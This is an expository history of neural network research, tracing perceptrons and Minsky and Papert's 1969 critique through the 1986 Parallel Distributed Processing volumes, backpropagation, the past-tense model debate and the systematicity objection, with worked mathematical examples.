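# The 1986 Parallel Distributed Processing volumes as a precedent for the return of dismissed AI approaches

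## What was dismissed: perceptrons and the 1969 critique

A neural network is a system of simple units joined by weighted connections, which learns by changing the weights. Researchers built the first ones in the 1950s, but by the end of the 1960s most AI researchers had given them up. The best-known landmark of their return is *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), two volumes by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues in the PDP Research Group. Interest faded again in the 1990s. Since the 2010s, deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has dominated AI.

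People often cite this history to argue for patience with unpopular ideas. They reason that if most of a field could be wrong about neural networks for the better part of twenty years, it may be wrong about other approaches it has dropped. Whether that follows depends largely on what the field dropped in the 1960s and why, because the return of a disproved idea would be much stranger than the return of one that people had merely stopped funding.

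### How a perceptron learns

A single unit does very little. It receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it came in on, and adds up the products. If the sum reaches a set value, the threshold, the unit outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

Designers usually arrange units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

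Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, began work on such networks in 1957, as Nilsson (2010) recounts in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. He called them perceptrons and meant them as models of human learning and memory. His group's main machine, the Mark I, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units, and 8 response units that gave the answer. Each association unit took input from at most 40 sensors through fixed connections, wired largely at random. Only the connections from association units to response units could change, and small electric motors changed them by turning volume controls. Researchers call the Mark I a single-layer perceptron because only one of its two layers of connections had adjustable weights.

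Training works by correcting mistakes. The trainer presents a pattern, compares the unit's output o with the correct output t, and changes each weight by

Δw = η(t − o)x,

where x is the input on that connection and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. A right answer makes t − o zero, and nothing changes. Suppose the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold and η are both 0.5, and the input (0, 1) ought to give 1. The sum is 0.4, so the unit wrongly stays silent. The rule adds 0.5 to the second weight and leaves the first alone, because the first input was 0. The same input now gives a sum of 0.9, and the unit fires. (The threshold can learn in the same way, if one treats it as the weight of an extra input that is always on.)

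Rosenblatt also had the perceptron convergence theorem, which guarantees that if some setting of the weights solves a classification task, the rule will find a solution after finitely many corrections. The theorem does not establish whether such a setting exists. Marvin Minsky, later the perceptron's most effective critic, said he hadn't believed the theorem at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

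Publicity for the perceptron went well beyond what it could do. When the US Navy, which funded the project, presented it to the press in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration was a computer simulation that learned to tell squares on the left of a field from squares on the right, and got 97 out of 100 right. According to Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which is based on interviews with many of the people involved, the simulation could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over the same field. The perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina, not by shape.

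### Why one layer of weights cannot compute XOR

The standard example of a task with no solution is XOR (exclusive or), which requires an output of 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the two inputs connect directly to one output unit, each of the four possible input pairs puts a condition on the weights.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Required output | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 < θ |
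| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first condition makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ and w₁ + w₂ must exceed θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training procedure can find them. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and a unit can only divide the square with a straight line. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

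Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit has input weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. When it fires, it sends −2 to the output unit, which also receives both inputs directly with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. The output unit gets 1 and fires when one input is on, but gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire when both are on. The added unit is now called a hidden unit because the training data specify what the output should be, but not what this unit should do.

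Specialists knew the limits of single-layer perceptrons well before 1969. Olazaran quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate them. Hawkins observed that several layers can compute any logical function, but reported that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate ones.

Popular accounts tend to miss that an association unit in Rosenblatt's machine occupies the same position as the added unit. If its fixed wiring happens to make it fire only when both inputs are on, the perceptron can compute XOR. The impossibility holds for one layer of weights on the raw inputs, so a critic who wanted to show a serious limit of real perceptrons had to ask which inputs the association units would need to receive.

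### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, asked that question in *Perceptrons* (1969). Both belonged to the rival programme, symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules. They defined the "order" of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points feeding any one association unit. In their view, the point of the design was to keep the order low, because the appeal of a parallel machine is that it combines many small, local observations. It loses that appeal if one unit has to inspect the entire picture.

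Parity is the task of telling whether the number of active points is odd, and XOR is parity on a retina of two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron that computes parity must have an association unit that sees every point. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity on n points. Parity depends only on how many points are active, so shuffling the points gives another perceptron that computes it, and the average of the perceptrons from all possible shuffles computes it too. The sum that reaches the output unit of this averaged perceptron is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of active points. That polynomial must be below the threshold at m = 0, above it at 1, below it at 2, and so on up to n, so it crosses the threshold at least n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k is at least n.

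Their other main example was connectedness, or whether the figure on the retina is all in one piece. The necessary order grows without limit as the retina grows, and on a retina of 100 by 100 some units would have to cover many hundreds of points. For association units that each cover only a small circular patch, the proof repeats the XOR argument. A long figure can be in two pieces, become one piece if either end changes alone, and be in two pieces again if both ends change. No unit covers both ends. Each change on its own must push the sum over the threshold, so both together push it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary serial computer can settle connectedness with very little memory.

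Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to these networks, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". In the same passage, they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for many layers.

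David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that the book attacked "a temporary handhold" as if it were the finished structure. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That is a fair defense of perceptrons as models of human perception, but a weaker one if the goal is a machine that can pick an object out from its background. Rosenblatt himself had listed that problem in 1962 among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

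### Did one book kill the field?

In the familiar story, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended research on perceptrons. Minsky told it that way in a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, saying that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, but "our book put a stop to those".

Two of the three main American projects that Olazaran studied had moved on before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, which fits badly with the view that the book ended them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had its own learning rule, which corrects weights in proportion to the error. The group could train the first layer of a network when the second was fixed, but it had no general method for training both. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 they turned to adaptive antennas and filters, where the same rule worked very well.

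The group at the Stanford Research Institute was still getting results. According to Nilsson, a member, its last system read hand-printed program code with just over 98% accuracy. Some of that accuracy came from a program that used the grammar of the language to choose among the network's candidate readings. But the group couldn't train a second layer either. As its money ran out in the mid-1960s, it moved to symbolic AI, hired a former student of Minsky's to teach it the programming language LISP, and built a mobile robot.

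Rosenblatt continued his work with little funding. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of forty or fifty thousand dollars, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could give millions but had chosen to fund symbolic AI. An official at the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before *Perceptrons* was published. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971.

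None of this fully clears Minsky and Papert, because their arguments were circulating years before the book. Minsky had published some of them by 1961, and he and Rosenblatt, who had known each other at the Bronx High School of Science, were notorious for quarrelling on stage at conferences. Charles Rosen, a rival of Minsky's who led the Stanford Research Institute project, guessed that Minsky resented the fame of Rosenblatt, an upstart in a field Minsky had tried and left. Still, Widrow and Rosen remembered the training problem as the great obstacle, and they had run into it in their own work.

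Olazaran also argues that the theorems can't have decided the matter, because both camps had the same theorems and drew opposite conclusions. On this account, the book came to be read as a refutation because symbolic AI had won and had the money, the students and a hold on the digital computer. Olazaran repeats the argument in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) and adds that the revival of the 1980s led to the official history being rewritten.

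Part of Olazaran's account is easy to accept. No theorem in *Perceptrons* extends the single-layer results to multilayer networks, so something else persuaded readers that the limits applied there too, and the prestige of symbolic AI is the obvious candidate. The rest of the account owes a lot to his method. He works in a school of sociology that holds, as a principle, that technical superiority is the outcome of a scientific controversy and never its cause, so he was not going to conclude that technical difficulties settled this one. The interviews support a simpler reading, that several able groups had spent years failing to train multilayer networks and sensibly left for something that worked.

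In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert gives his own side by retelling the familiar story as a parody of Snow White. Cybernetics has two daughters, a natural one who builds models from neurons and an artificial one who builds them from programs. The artificial sister wants Lord DARPA's riches for herself and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the natural sister, Snow White. They bring back a pig's heart as false proof of her death, and she lives.

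Papert admits to "some hostility" behind the research for *Perceptrons* and to a belief that neural networks were wasting money and effort, but he denies that the aim was to kill anything. He says the book asked which tasks a perceptron is good for, and more than half of it reports things perceptrons can do. In his account, AI researchers took it as proof that networks were bad in general because their culture wanted universal verdicts on mechanisms. He credits the revival to a change in intellectual fashion and doubts that better machines or algorithms explain it, since the new demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". His defence of the book's contents holds up, because the theorems are about particular tasks. His account of the motive is harder to credit in full, because it came after the revival and is hard to reconcile with Minsky's satisfaction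 in 1981.

### Four meanings of "dismissed"

Saying a field dismissed an approach can mean that someone refuted it, informed people judged it unpromising, funders stopped paying for it, or it went out of fashion. With perceptrons, these did not all happen together.

Minsky and Papert showed that perceptrons with one adjustable layer and local association units cannot do certain tasks. Those results still stand, but they refuted only a small part of the approach, which did not include multilayer networks.

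Supporters as well as critics judged neural networks unpromising. Nilsson told Olazaran that by 1965 or 1966 he thought his group had got about as far as it could, though he still expected networks to be useful some day. This forecast was based on a real failure, the lack of any good way to train more than one layer, and would no longer hold once somebody found one.

Funding also fell, though never to zero, and partly for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Growth in American science spending slowed from about 1965, and an amendment to the 1970 defence budget required military research to show direct military relevance. A Cornell colleague blamed that amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's last grants.

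The name of Widrow's basic device, the adaline, was originally short for "adaptive linear neuron". After the crash, when neural terms were out of fashion, his group said it stood for "adaptive linear element". The device prospered under the new description, and Widrow remarked that even the cheapest modems came to contain what was in effect a single neuron.

The first decline, also called the perceptron winter, was mostly a matter of discouragement, money and reputation. At its centre was a narrow mathematical result that many people took to be broader than it was. Some researchers kept working through the 1970s despite the discouragement, usually closer to neuroscience or psychology than to AI, and Europe was relatively strong. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections organise themselves into maps. James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen studied associative memory,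 and Stephen Grossberg built networks that learn without a teacher. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked in Japan, and in Britain Geoffrey Hinton was writing about vision. Rumelhart later described such people as "pretty much in isolation, and pretty much not very visible".

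## What the 1986 volumes added: backpropagation and learned representations

In the early 1980s several of these isolated researchers began to work together. Rumelhart and Ronald Williams were at the University of California, San Diego. By 1985, when they issued early versions of their best-known chapters, McClelland and Hinton were at Carnegie Mellon University, McClelland in psychology and Hinton in computer science. They and their colleagues called themselves the PDP Research Group, after parallel distributed processing. "Parallel" means that many simple units work at once, and "distributed" means that no single unit or connection holds a fact by itself.

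The first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* covers the general framework and several ways of training networks. The second applies them to psychology and biology, with chapters on how children learn verbs and how people process sentences.

The group was arguing against the symbolic view of the mind as a program that runs one step at a time. In *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) review the findings that made the group doubt this view. One early theory of reading had three stages, which identified the features of the letters, then the letters, then the word. But people recognise a letter more accurately inside a familiar word than on its own, which is hard to explain if the letter stage has to finish before the word stage starts. People also use meaning to work out the grammar of a sentence. In "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", readers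 assume the binoculars were used for seeing. In "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", they assume the birdwatcher has the binoculars, because they know that birds don't use them. A parser that uses only grammatical categories can't choose between these interpretations.

These findings count against strictly serial, all-or-nothing rule systems. They count less against symbolic AI in general, since some symbolic models also let several rules of different strengths compete.

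### Distributed representation

The simplest way to represent four animals in a network is to give each its own unit. In a distributed representation, each animal is a pattern over many units, and each unit can be part of many patterns. Suppose six units feed an output unit that should fire for animals that fly. Its threshold is 1 and all its weights start at 0. A trainer presents the robin once and applies the perceptron rule with a step size of 0.5, which raises the weight of each of the robin's three active units to 0.5.

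| Animal | Pattern | Sum at the "flies" unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robin | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1.5 |
| Canary | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 1.0 |
| Penguin | 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 1.0 |
| Salmon | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 |

The unit now fires for the canary as well, although nobody trained it on canaries, because the canary's pattern overlaps with the robin's. If each animal had its own unit, training on the robin would not have carried over to the canary. The unit also fires for the penguin, which is wrong. Correcting that lowers three weights by 0.5, and two of them count toward the robin's sum, which drops to 0.5. After one more training step on the robin, the unit responds correctly to all four animals. It has gotten the robin right, then wrong, then right again, without being given a rule about birds or a list of exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland saw the same sequence in children learning verbs.

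All of this depends on the codes, which here were chosen by a person. If the robin's code had overlapped with the salmon's, the wrong properties would have carried over. To learn good codes itself, a network would need a way to train its hidden units, which Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute had failed to find.

### How backpropagation works

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the eighth chapter of the first volume, gave a method. It starts by replacing the perceptron's threshold. A threshold unit is no use here because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on its output, and occasionally makes the output jump. The authors mostly used logistic units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Unit j adds up its weighted inputs and a bias bⱼ, which works like a threshold with its sign reversed:

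netⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢoᵢ + bⱼ

oⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−netⱼ))

Here oᵢ is the output of unit i, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j. The slope of this curve is oⱼ(1 − oⱼ). For one training example with targets tₖ, the error is

E = ½ Σₖ (tₖ − oₖ)².

The aim is to find how E changes with each weight, and then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers E. A weight wⱼᵢ can affect the error only by changing netⱼ, and a small increase in the weight raises netⱼ by oᵢ times that amount. Let δⱼ ("delta") stand for −∂E/∂netⱼ, the rate at which the error falls as netⱼ rises. By the chain rule, −∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼoᵢ, so the weight change is

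Δwⱼᵢ = ηδⱼoᵢ.

This has the same form as Rosenblatt's rule, with δⱼ in place of the plain difference between target and output. For an output unit, differentiating E gives

δₖ = (tₖ − oₖ)oₖ(1 − oₖ).

A hidden unit has no target, but it can affect the error only through the units it feeds, and their deltas are already known. Applying the chain rule again gives

δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ.

The computer runs the network forward to get the outputs, computes the deltas at the output layer, and then works backwards to compute the deltas for the earlier layers, one layer at a time. This backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Changing each weight separately to measure its effect on the error would take a forward pass for every weight.

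An example network has two inputs, two hidden units A and B, one output unit and no biases. The input is (1, 0), the target is 1 and η is 0.5. A has input weights (0.5, 0.5), B has (−0.5, 0.5), and the output weights are 1 from A and −1 from B. The sums at A and B are 0.5 and −0.5, so their outputs are 0.622 and 0.378. The output unit's sum is 0.245, and its output is 0.561.

The output unit's delta is (1 − 0.561) × 0.561 × 0.439, or 0.108. A's slope is 0.622 × 0.378, or 0.235. Multiplying this slope by 0.108 and by A's output weight of 1 gives A a delta of 0.025. B has the same slope but an output weight of −1, so its delta is −0.025.

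| Connection | Old weight | Change | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 to A | 0.5 | +0.013 | 0.513 |
| Input 2 to A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 to B | −0.5 | −0.013 | −0.513 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A to output | 1 | +0.034 | 1.034 |
| B to output | −1 | +0.020 | −0.980 |

With the new weights, the same input gives 0.569 instead of 0.561. The steps are small, so even toy problems can take thousands of presentations. If A and B began with the same weights, they would get the same deltas and remain identical, so Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams started from small random weights.

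### What the hidden units learned

Backpropagation only adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change makes the error worse although a better setting exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues could not prove that this wouldn't happen, so they ran experiments instead.

Rumelhart and colleagues' first example was XOR. The run they describe used one hidden unit plus direct connections from the inputs to the output, and solved the problem after 558 sweeps through the four input pairs. The hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off, roughly the reverse of the hand-built solution, in which it comes on when both are on. Only two of their hundreds of XOR runs got stuck. That rate depends on the initial weights. Kolen and Pollack later found that backpropagation is extremely sensitive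 to these weights, and that their overall size strongly affects how much training times vary.

They also trained networks on parity, Minsky and Papert's own example. With four inputs and four hidden units, the network solved it after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. The hidden units had come to work as a counter, in which the number of units that came on equalled the number of inputs that were off. This was new because the network had learned to count through training, without anyone designing the counter. The result is consistent with the theorem in *Perceptrons*, which requires at least one hidden unit to take input from all four input units, because every hidden unit in this network could do so.

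In one task, the network had to tell whether a string of six bits was symmetric about its centre. The researchers were surprised that two hidden units were enough. Training gave each hidden unit equal and opposite weights for mirror-image positions, so the inputs from a symmetric string cancelled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives every possible half-string a different total, so the inputs from an asymmetric string could not cancel out. The researchers had not thought of this solution.

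Binary addition was the one problem that reliably produced local minima. With two hidden units, the fewest that could solve it, about half the runs failed, but adding a third fixed this for two-bit numbers. In another experiment, networks had to tell a T from a C anywhere on a grid. The hidden units all had to share one set of weights, so whatever they learned in one place applied everywhere. Fukushima had used a similar procedure in 1980.

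In most of these tasks the network saw every possible case during training, so the results show that backpropagation can find useful features but give little evidence of how well it handles new cases. Rumelhart and colleagues admit that on small problems the solutions sometimes failed to generalise. The best evidence that a network could generalise comes from one trained to complete 20 short sequences and tested on five others. It completed four of the five correctly, and all five when the researchers repeated the run from different starting weights.

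Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pessimism about multilayer machines "was misplaced". They were right in practice, though their evidence was good results on toy problems, not a convergence theorem.

### Who invented backpropagation?

The mathematics of backpropagation predates the 1986 volumes. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the efficient backward use of the chain rule in a master's thesis on rounding errors that did not involve neural networks. Paul Werbos described backpropagation in a 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis. Almost no one read it, according to the chapter *Neural Networks Reborn* in the online history *From Gears to Genius*. In 1985 David Parker published the method, which he had derived independently and called "learning-logic", and Yann LeCun, working in France, published a roughly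 similar scheme. The 1986 chapter on backpropagation credits Parker and LeCun but doesn't mention Linnainmaa or Werbos.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had issued the chapter as a technical report under the same title in September 1985. In October 1986 they published a short version in *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which reached a far wider audience.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did not discover the chain rule, and they weren't the first to apply it to a network. They described their main empirical contribution as showing that local minima, which looked fatal, made no difference in a wide variety of tasks. They also added the learning of representations, which appears in the titles of both their 1986 papers. Hinton's *Connectionist Learning Procedures* describes the goal as getting units that are neither input nor output to "represent important features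 of the task domain". The counter and the symmetry detector showed, at least on a small scale, that this does happen, which a derivation alone could not show.

*An Introduction to Connectionist Theories of Semantic Cognition* (Benjamin, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks that learn gradually from their errors separate broad categories first and fine ones later, as children do. An early model of Rumelhart's showed this pattern, and today's language models still show it.

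### The past-tense model

The volumes made a more ambitious claim about psychology than about learning methods, and the best-known test of that claim was a model of how children learn the English past tense. Children often begin with a few correct forms, such as "came" and "went". Later they say "comed" or "goed" and add "-ed" to invented verbs. Many linguists took this as evidence that children had learned a rule. Eventually children return to the correct irregular forms.

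In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that behaviour can follow a rule even if the mechanism contains no statement of it. They compared this to a honeycomb, an analogy they took from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A honeycomb gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing on one another, though the wax contains no description of that shape.

Rumelhart and McClelland's model had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's basic form and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Every input connected directly to every output, so the model had 211,600 adjustable weights. To represent the order of sounds, each unit stood for a run of three phonetic features, such as a stop consonant, then a vowel, then a nasal. "Came" contains that run, as do many other words, so verbs that sounded alike shared many units.

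The model, the most debated in the volumes, had no hidden layer and did not use backpropagation. Its designers trained it with Rosenblatt's perceptron rule, adapted to output units that fired probabilistically. They also chose its features by hand, a shortcut that Rumelhart and colleagues point out in the backpropagation chapter.

Training began with ten passes through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. The next stage added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and made another 190 passes through all 420. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as the new verbs were added. For about 20 passes, the regularised forms were stronger than the correct ones, and then the correct forms slowly recovered. By the end, the model was almost perfect on all 420 verbs.

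Like preschool children, the model also tended to leave verbs that already end in t or d unchanged, and it had particular trouble with verbs like "blow" and "fly".

The authors then tested it on 86 verbs it had never seen. It got over 90% of the individual sound features right. Whole words were harder. The authors counted any form that passed a set strength as one of the model's answers, and for the 72 regular verbs in the test the results were:

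| Answers above the set strength | Verbs |
| --- | --- |
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

The model produced no past tense for "jump" or "soak", and for "mail" it produced both "mailed" and "membled". It did produce "wept" and "clung", though its training had not included "weep" or "cling", but it also produced "weeped" and "clinged".

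Papert remarked that the demonstrations of the 1980s could easily have been done in 1970. That is fair for XOR, where the whole network has seven adjustable numbers. It is less fair for this model. Rosenblatt's rule was available, but training the model took 260 hours of computer time even in the mid-1980s.

### The argument over rules

The most influential reply came in 1988 from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at MIT, and Alan Prince, a linguist at Brandeis University, in *On Language and Connectionism*. They called the model a tour de force and praised its precision as almost unheard of in the study of child language, but they then criticized it in detail over more than a hundred pages.

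Several of their objections concern how the model coded sounds. Runs of three sounds can't distinguish some words, such as *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand. The model could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to leave it unchanged, although no human language forms words by reversing them. And because it represented only sounds, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense.

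Pinker and Prince also counted 24 failures among the 72 new regular verbs. That count is somewhat harsh, because it includes 12 verbs for which the model gave the correct form among its answers. But even 12 failures is a lot for a pattern as simple as adding "-ed", after training on 336 regular verbs. Pinker and Prince attributed the failures to the model having no way to represent "any verb stem" regardless of its sound. Rumelhart and McClelland had already pointed out that young children make mistakes too. In a classic experiment, children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that children outgrow these mistakes, and that adults have no trouble forming the past tense of "soak".

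Pinker and Prince's most damaging objection was to the model's main success, the sequence of stages. The model's performance on irregular verbs dipped exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland raised the share of regular verbs in its training from 20% to 80%. They had defended this change by noting that children's vocabulary grows very quickly at some point and that rarer verbs are mostly regular. Pinker and Prince checked the records of real children and found that the share of regular verbs in their vocabulary stayed near 50% throughout, with no consistent rise before the errors began. A network of this kind can go through the three stages, but on this evidence children probably don't go through them for the same reason.

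Other networks would not necessarily fail in the same way, because many of the faults came from one hand-made code and a single layer of weights. Within a few years other researchers were repeating the exercise with hidden units and backpropagation. Connectionists also had a good point about irregular verbs, most of which, as Rogers and McClelland note, are partly regular. "Kept" and "said" change the vowel but still take the usual ending. If regular verbs follow a rule and irregular ones come from a memorised list, that shared ending has to be a coincidence. Pinker's side replied with evidence that the two kinds of verb behave differently, for example that a verb's frequency strongly affects how people produce irregular past tenses but hardly affects regular ones.

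Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) say in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* that it is not clear who won. This is something of a concession, since both are connectionists. But they add that language researchers now pay far more attention to statistical patterns because of the model.

In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell tried the past-tense task again with a modern network that takes in a verb one sound at a time and produces its past tense the same way. It overcame many of the flaws that Pinker and Prince had found. The following year Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater examined how the network handled invented verbs more closely. Its agreement with human answers varied a good deal between training runs, and even the combined results matched those answers less well than an older rule-based model did. Networks can learn the English past tense, but it is still an open question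 whether they learn it the way children do.

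## Why interest surged after 1986 and faded in the 1990s

In 1985 a meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara, California, drew 60 people. The next one, at Snowbird, Utah, in April 1986, drew 160 and turned applicants away. A San Diego conference in June 1987 had 1,500 people and 25 companies selling neural network products, and its successor in 1988 had 2,200 people. According to Olazaran, who collected these figures, Widrow went to the Snowbird meeting two decades after leaving the field to work on antennas and filters. A speaker there mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Nobody recognised Widrow, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. Two years later he was president of the new International Neural Network Society.

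Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, management researchers at MIT, estimated from 2,740 abstracts that the number of neural network researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In 1990 they surveyed 700 researchers in thirty countries and found that three quarters had entered the field since 1984. Electrical engineers made up 34% of those surveyed and physical scientists 19%. Only 5% came from psychology and cognitive science, the main subjects of the PDP volumes.

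Funding grew less than interest did. In 1988, a DARPA study directed by Widrow led to a proposal to spend $390 million on neural networks over eight years. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. One aim of the programme was to find out whether neural networks were better than symbolic AI and other existing methods.

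### Why so many people came

Backpropagation is the obvious cause of the surge in interest, and it spread partly because it was easy to try. In *Reflections on Connectionist Modeling*, French recalls that a ring-binder preprint of the PDP volumes arrived in his laboratory in 1985, when he was a graduate student. He programmed the method himself and found that it ran "as slow as molasses", but it worked, and he became a connectionist.

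The best-known early demonstration was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and chose a sound for the middle one. After about 12 hours of training on 1,024 words, it got 95% of the sounds right, and 78% on a passage it had not seen. DECtalk, a commercial program based on hand-written rules, was more accurate. But DECtalk had taken about 15 years of research and NETtalk a summer, and that difference impressed people more than NETtalk's accuracy did. The comparison was a little unfair, because the part of DECtalk that NETtalk imitated had taken only three years, as DECtalk's designer, Dennis Klatt, pointed out.

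Many of the physicists who came to the field were following John Hopfield, so backpropagation does not explain why so many came. Hopfield, himself a physicist, had described a network in 1982 in which the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. In a simple version, each unit's state s is +1 or −1, no unit connects to itself, and the whole network has an "energy".

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

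Units take turns adding up their weighted inputs and adopting the sign of the total. If a unit with total input h changes its state, the energy falls by 2|h|. Since the energy can't fall forever, the network must settle. With suitable weights, the settled states are stored memories, and a network started from a damaged version of a memory settles into the complete one. Physicists already had the mathematics for this from studying magnets.

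Computers had also become cheaper. Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s an efficient learning method meant one that needed a few thousand trials, whereas by the late 1980s a million was "not so bad". *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, adds that cheap machines helped researchers whom the symbolic camp had shut out of the big computing grants.

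Symbolic AI's troubles probably mattered less at the start. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. According to Cardon and colleagues, the market for these systems boomed in the mid-1980s and then collapsed, partly because vendors also sold very expensive specialised workstations just as personal computers took off. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how funding for start-ups dried up and companies renamed the same rule-based technology "business logic". The collapse came too late to start the surge of 1986, though it later weakened symbolic AI as a competitor. Psychologists' doubts about symbolic models predated the collapse and fit the timing of the surge better.

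*Attaining landmark status* (2019), a study based on interviews, reviews and citation records, attributes the success of the PDP volumes largely to rhetoric and circumstance. The books came out at an opportune moment, circulated well, and were vague enough about how the models related to the brain to suit a very wide audience. This helps explain why they came to represent the revival, but it explains the revival itself less well, because Hopfield's network was already attracting people and engineers could run backpropagation on their own problems without caring about the brain. Some revival would probably have happened without the books, though with less psychology in it.

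### The objection from "Mary loves Paul"

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the excitement over neural networks changed nothing in the theory of the mind. Their argument started from systematicity, the fact that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. Anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul, for example, can also think that Paul loves Mary. A symbolic system has this property by design, because the two thoughts are the same symbols in a different arrangement. Units in a network only excite or inhibit one another, and nothing in that design rules out a network that can represent one thought but not the other.

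A network with one unit for Mary, one for Paul and one for loving can't distinguish "Mary loves Paul" from "Paul loves Mary", because both thoughts activate the same three units. Giving each person two units, one as lover and one as beloved, removes the confusion, but then what the network learns about Mary as lover does not carry over to Mary as beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could be systematic only by implementing a symbol system. In that case, they would be a theory of the mind's hardware, and psychologists could keep their symbolic theories of thought.

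Paul Smolensky, a member of the PDP group, replied that a distributed pattern can have parts without being made of symbols. He later worked out a way to build such patterns, the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one pattern by every number in another. For example, Mary could be (1, 1) and Paul (1, −1), with the role of lover as (1, 1) and the role of beloved as (1, −1).

| Item | Pattern |
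| --- | --- |
| Mary as lover | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Paul as beloved | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| Sum: Mary loves Paul | 2, 0, 0, 2 |
| Paul as lover | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Mary as beloved | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Sum: Paul loves Mary | 2, 0, 0, −2 |

The same four units now represent the two thoughts with different patterns. Multiplying each half of a pattern by the corresponding number in the lover's code and adding the results identifies the lover. The first thought gives (2, 2), which is twice Mary, and the second gives (2, −2), which is twice Paul. This shows that a network can represent such structure, but Smolensky designed the scheme by hand, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could still argue that it was really a symbol system.

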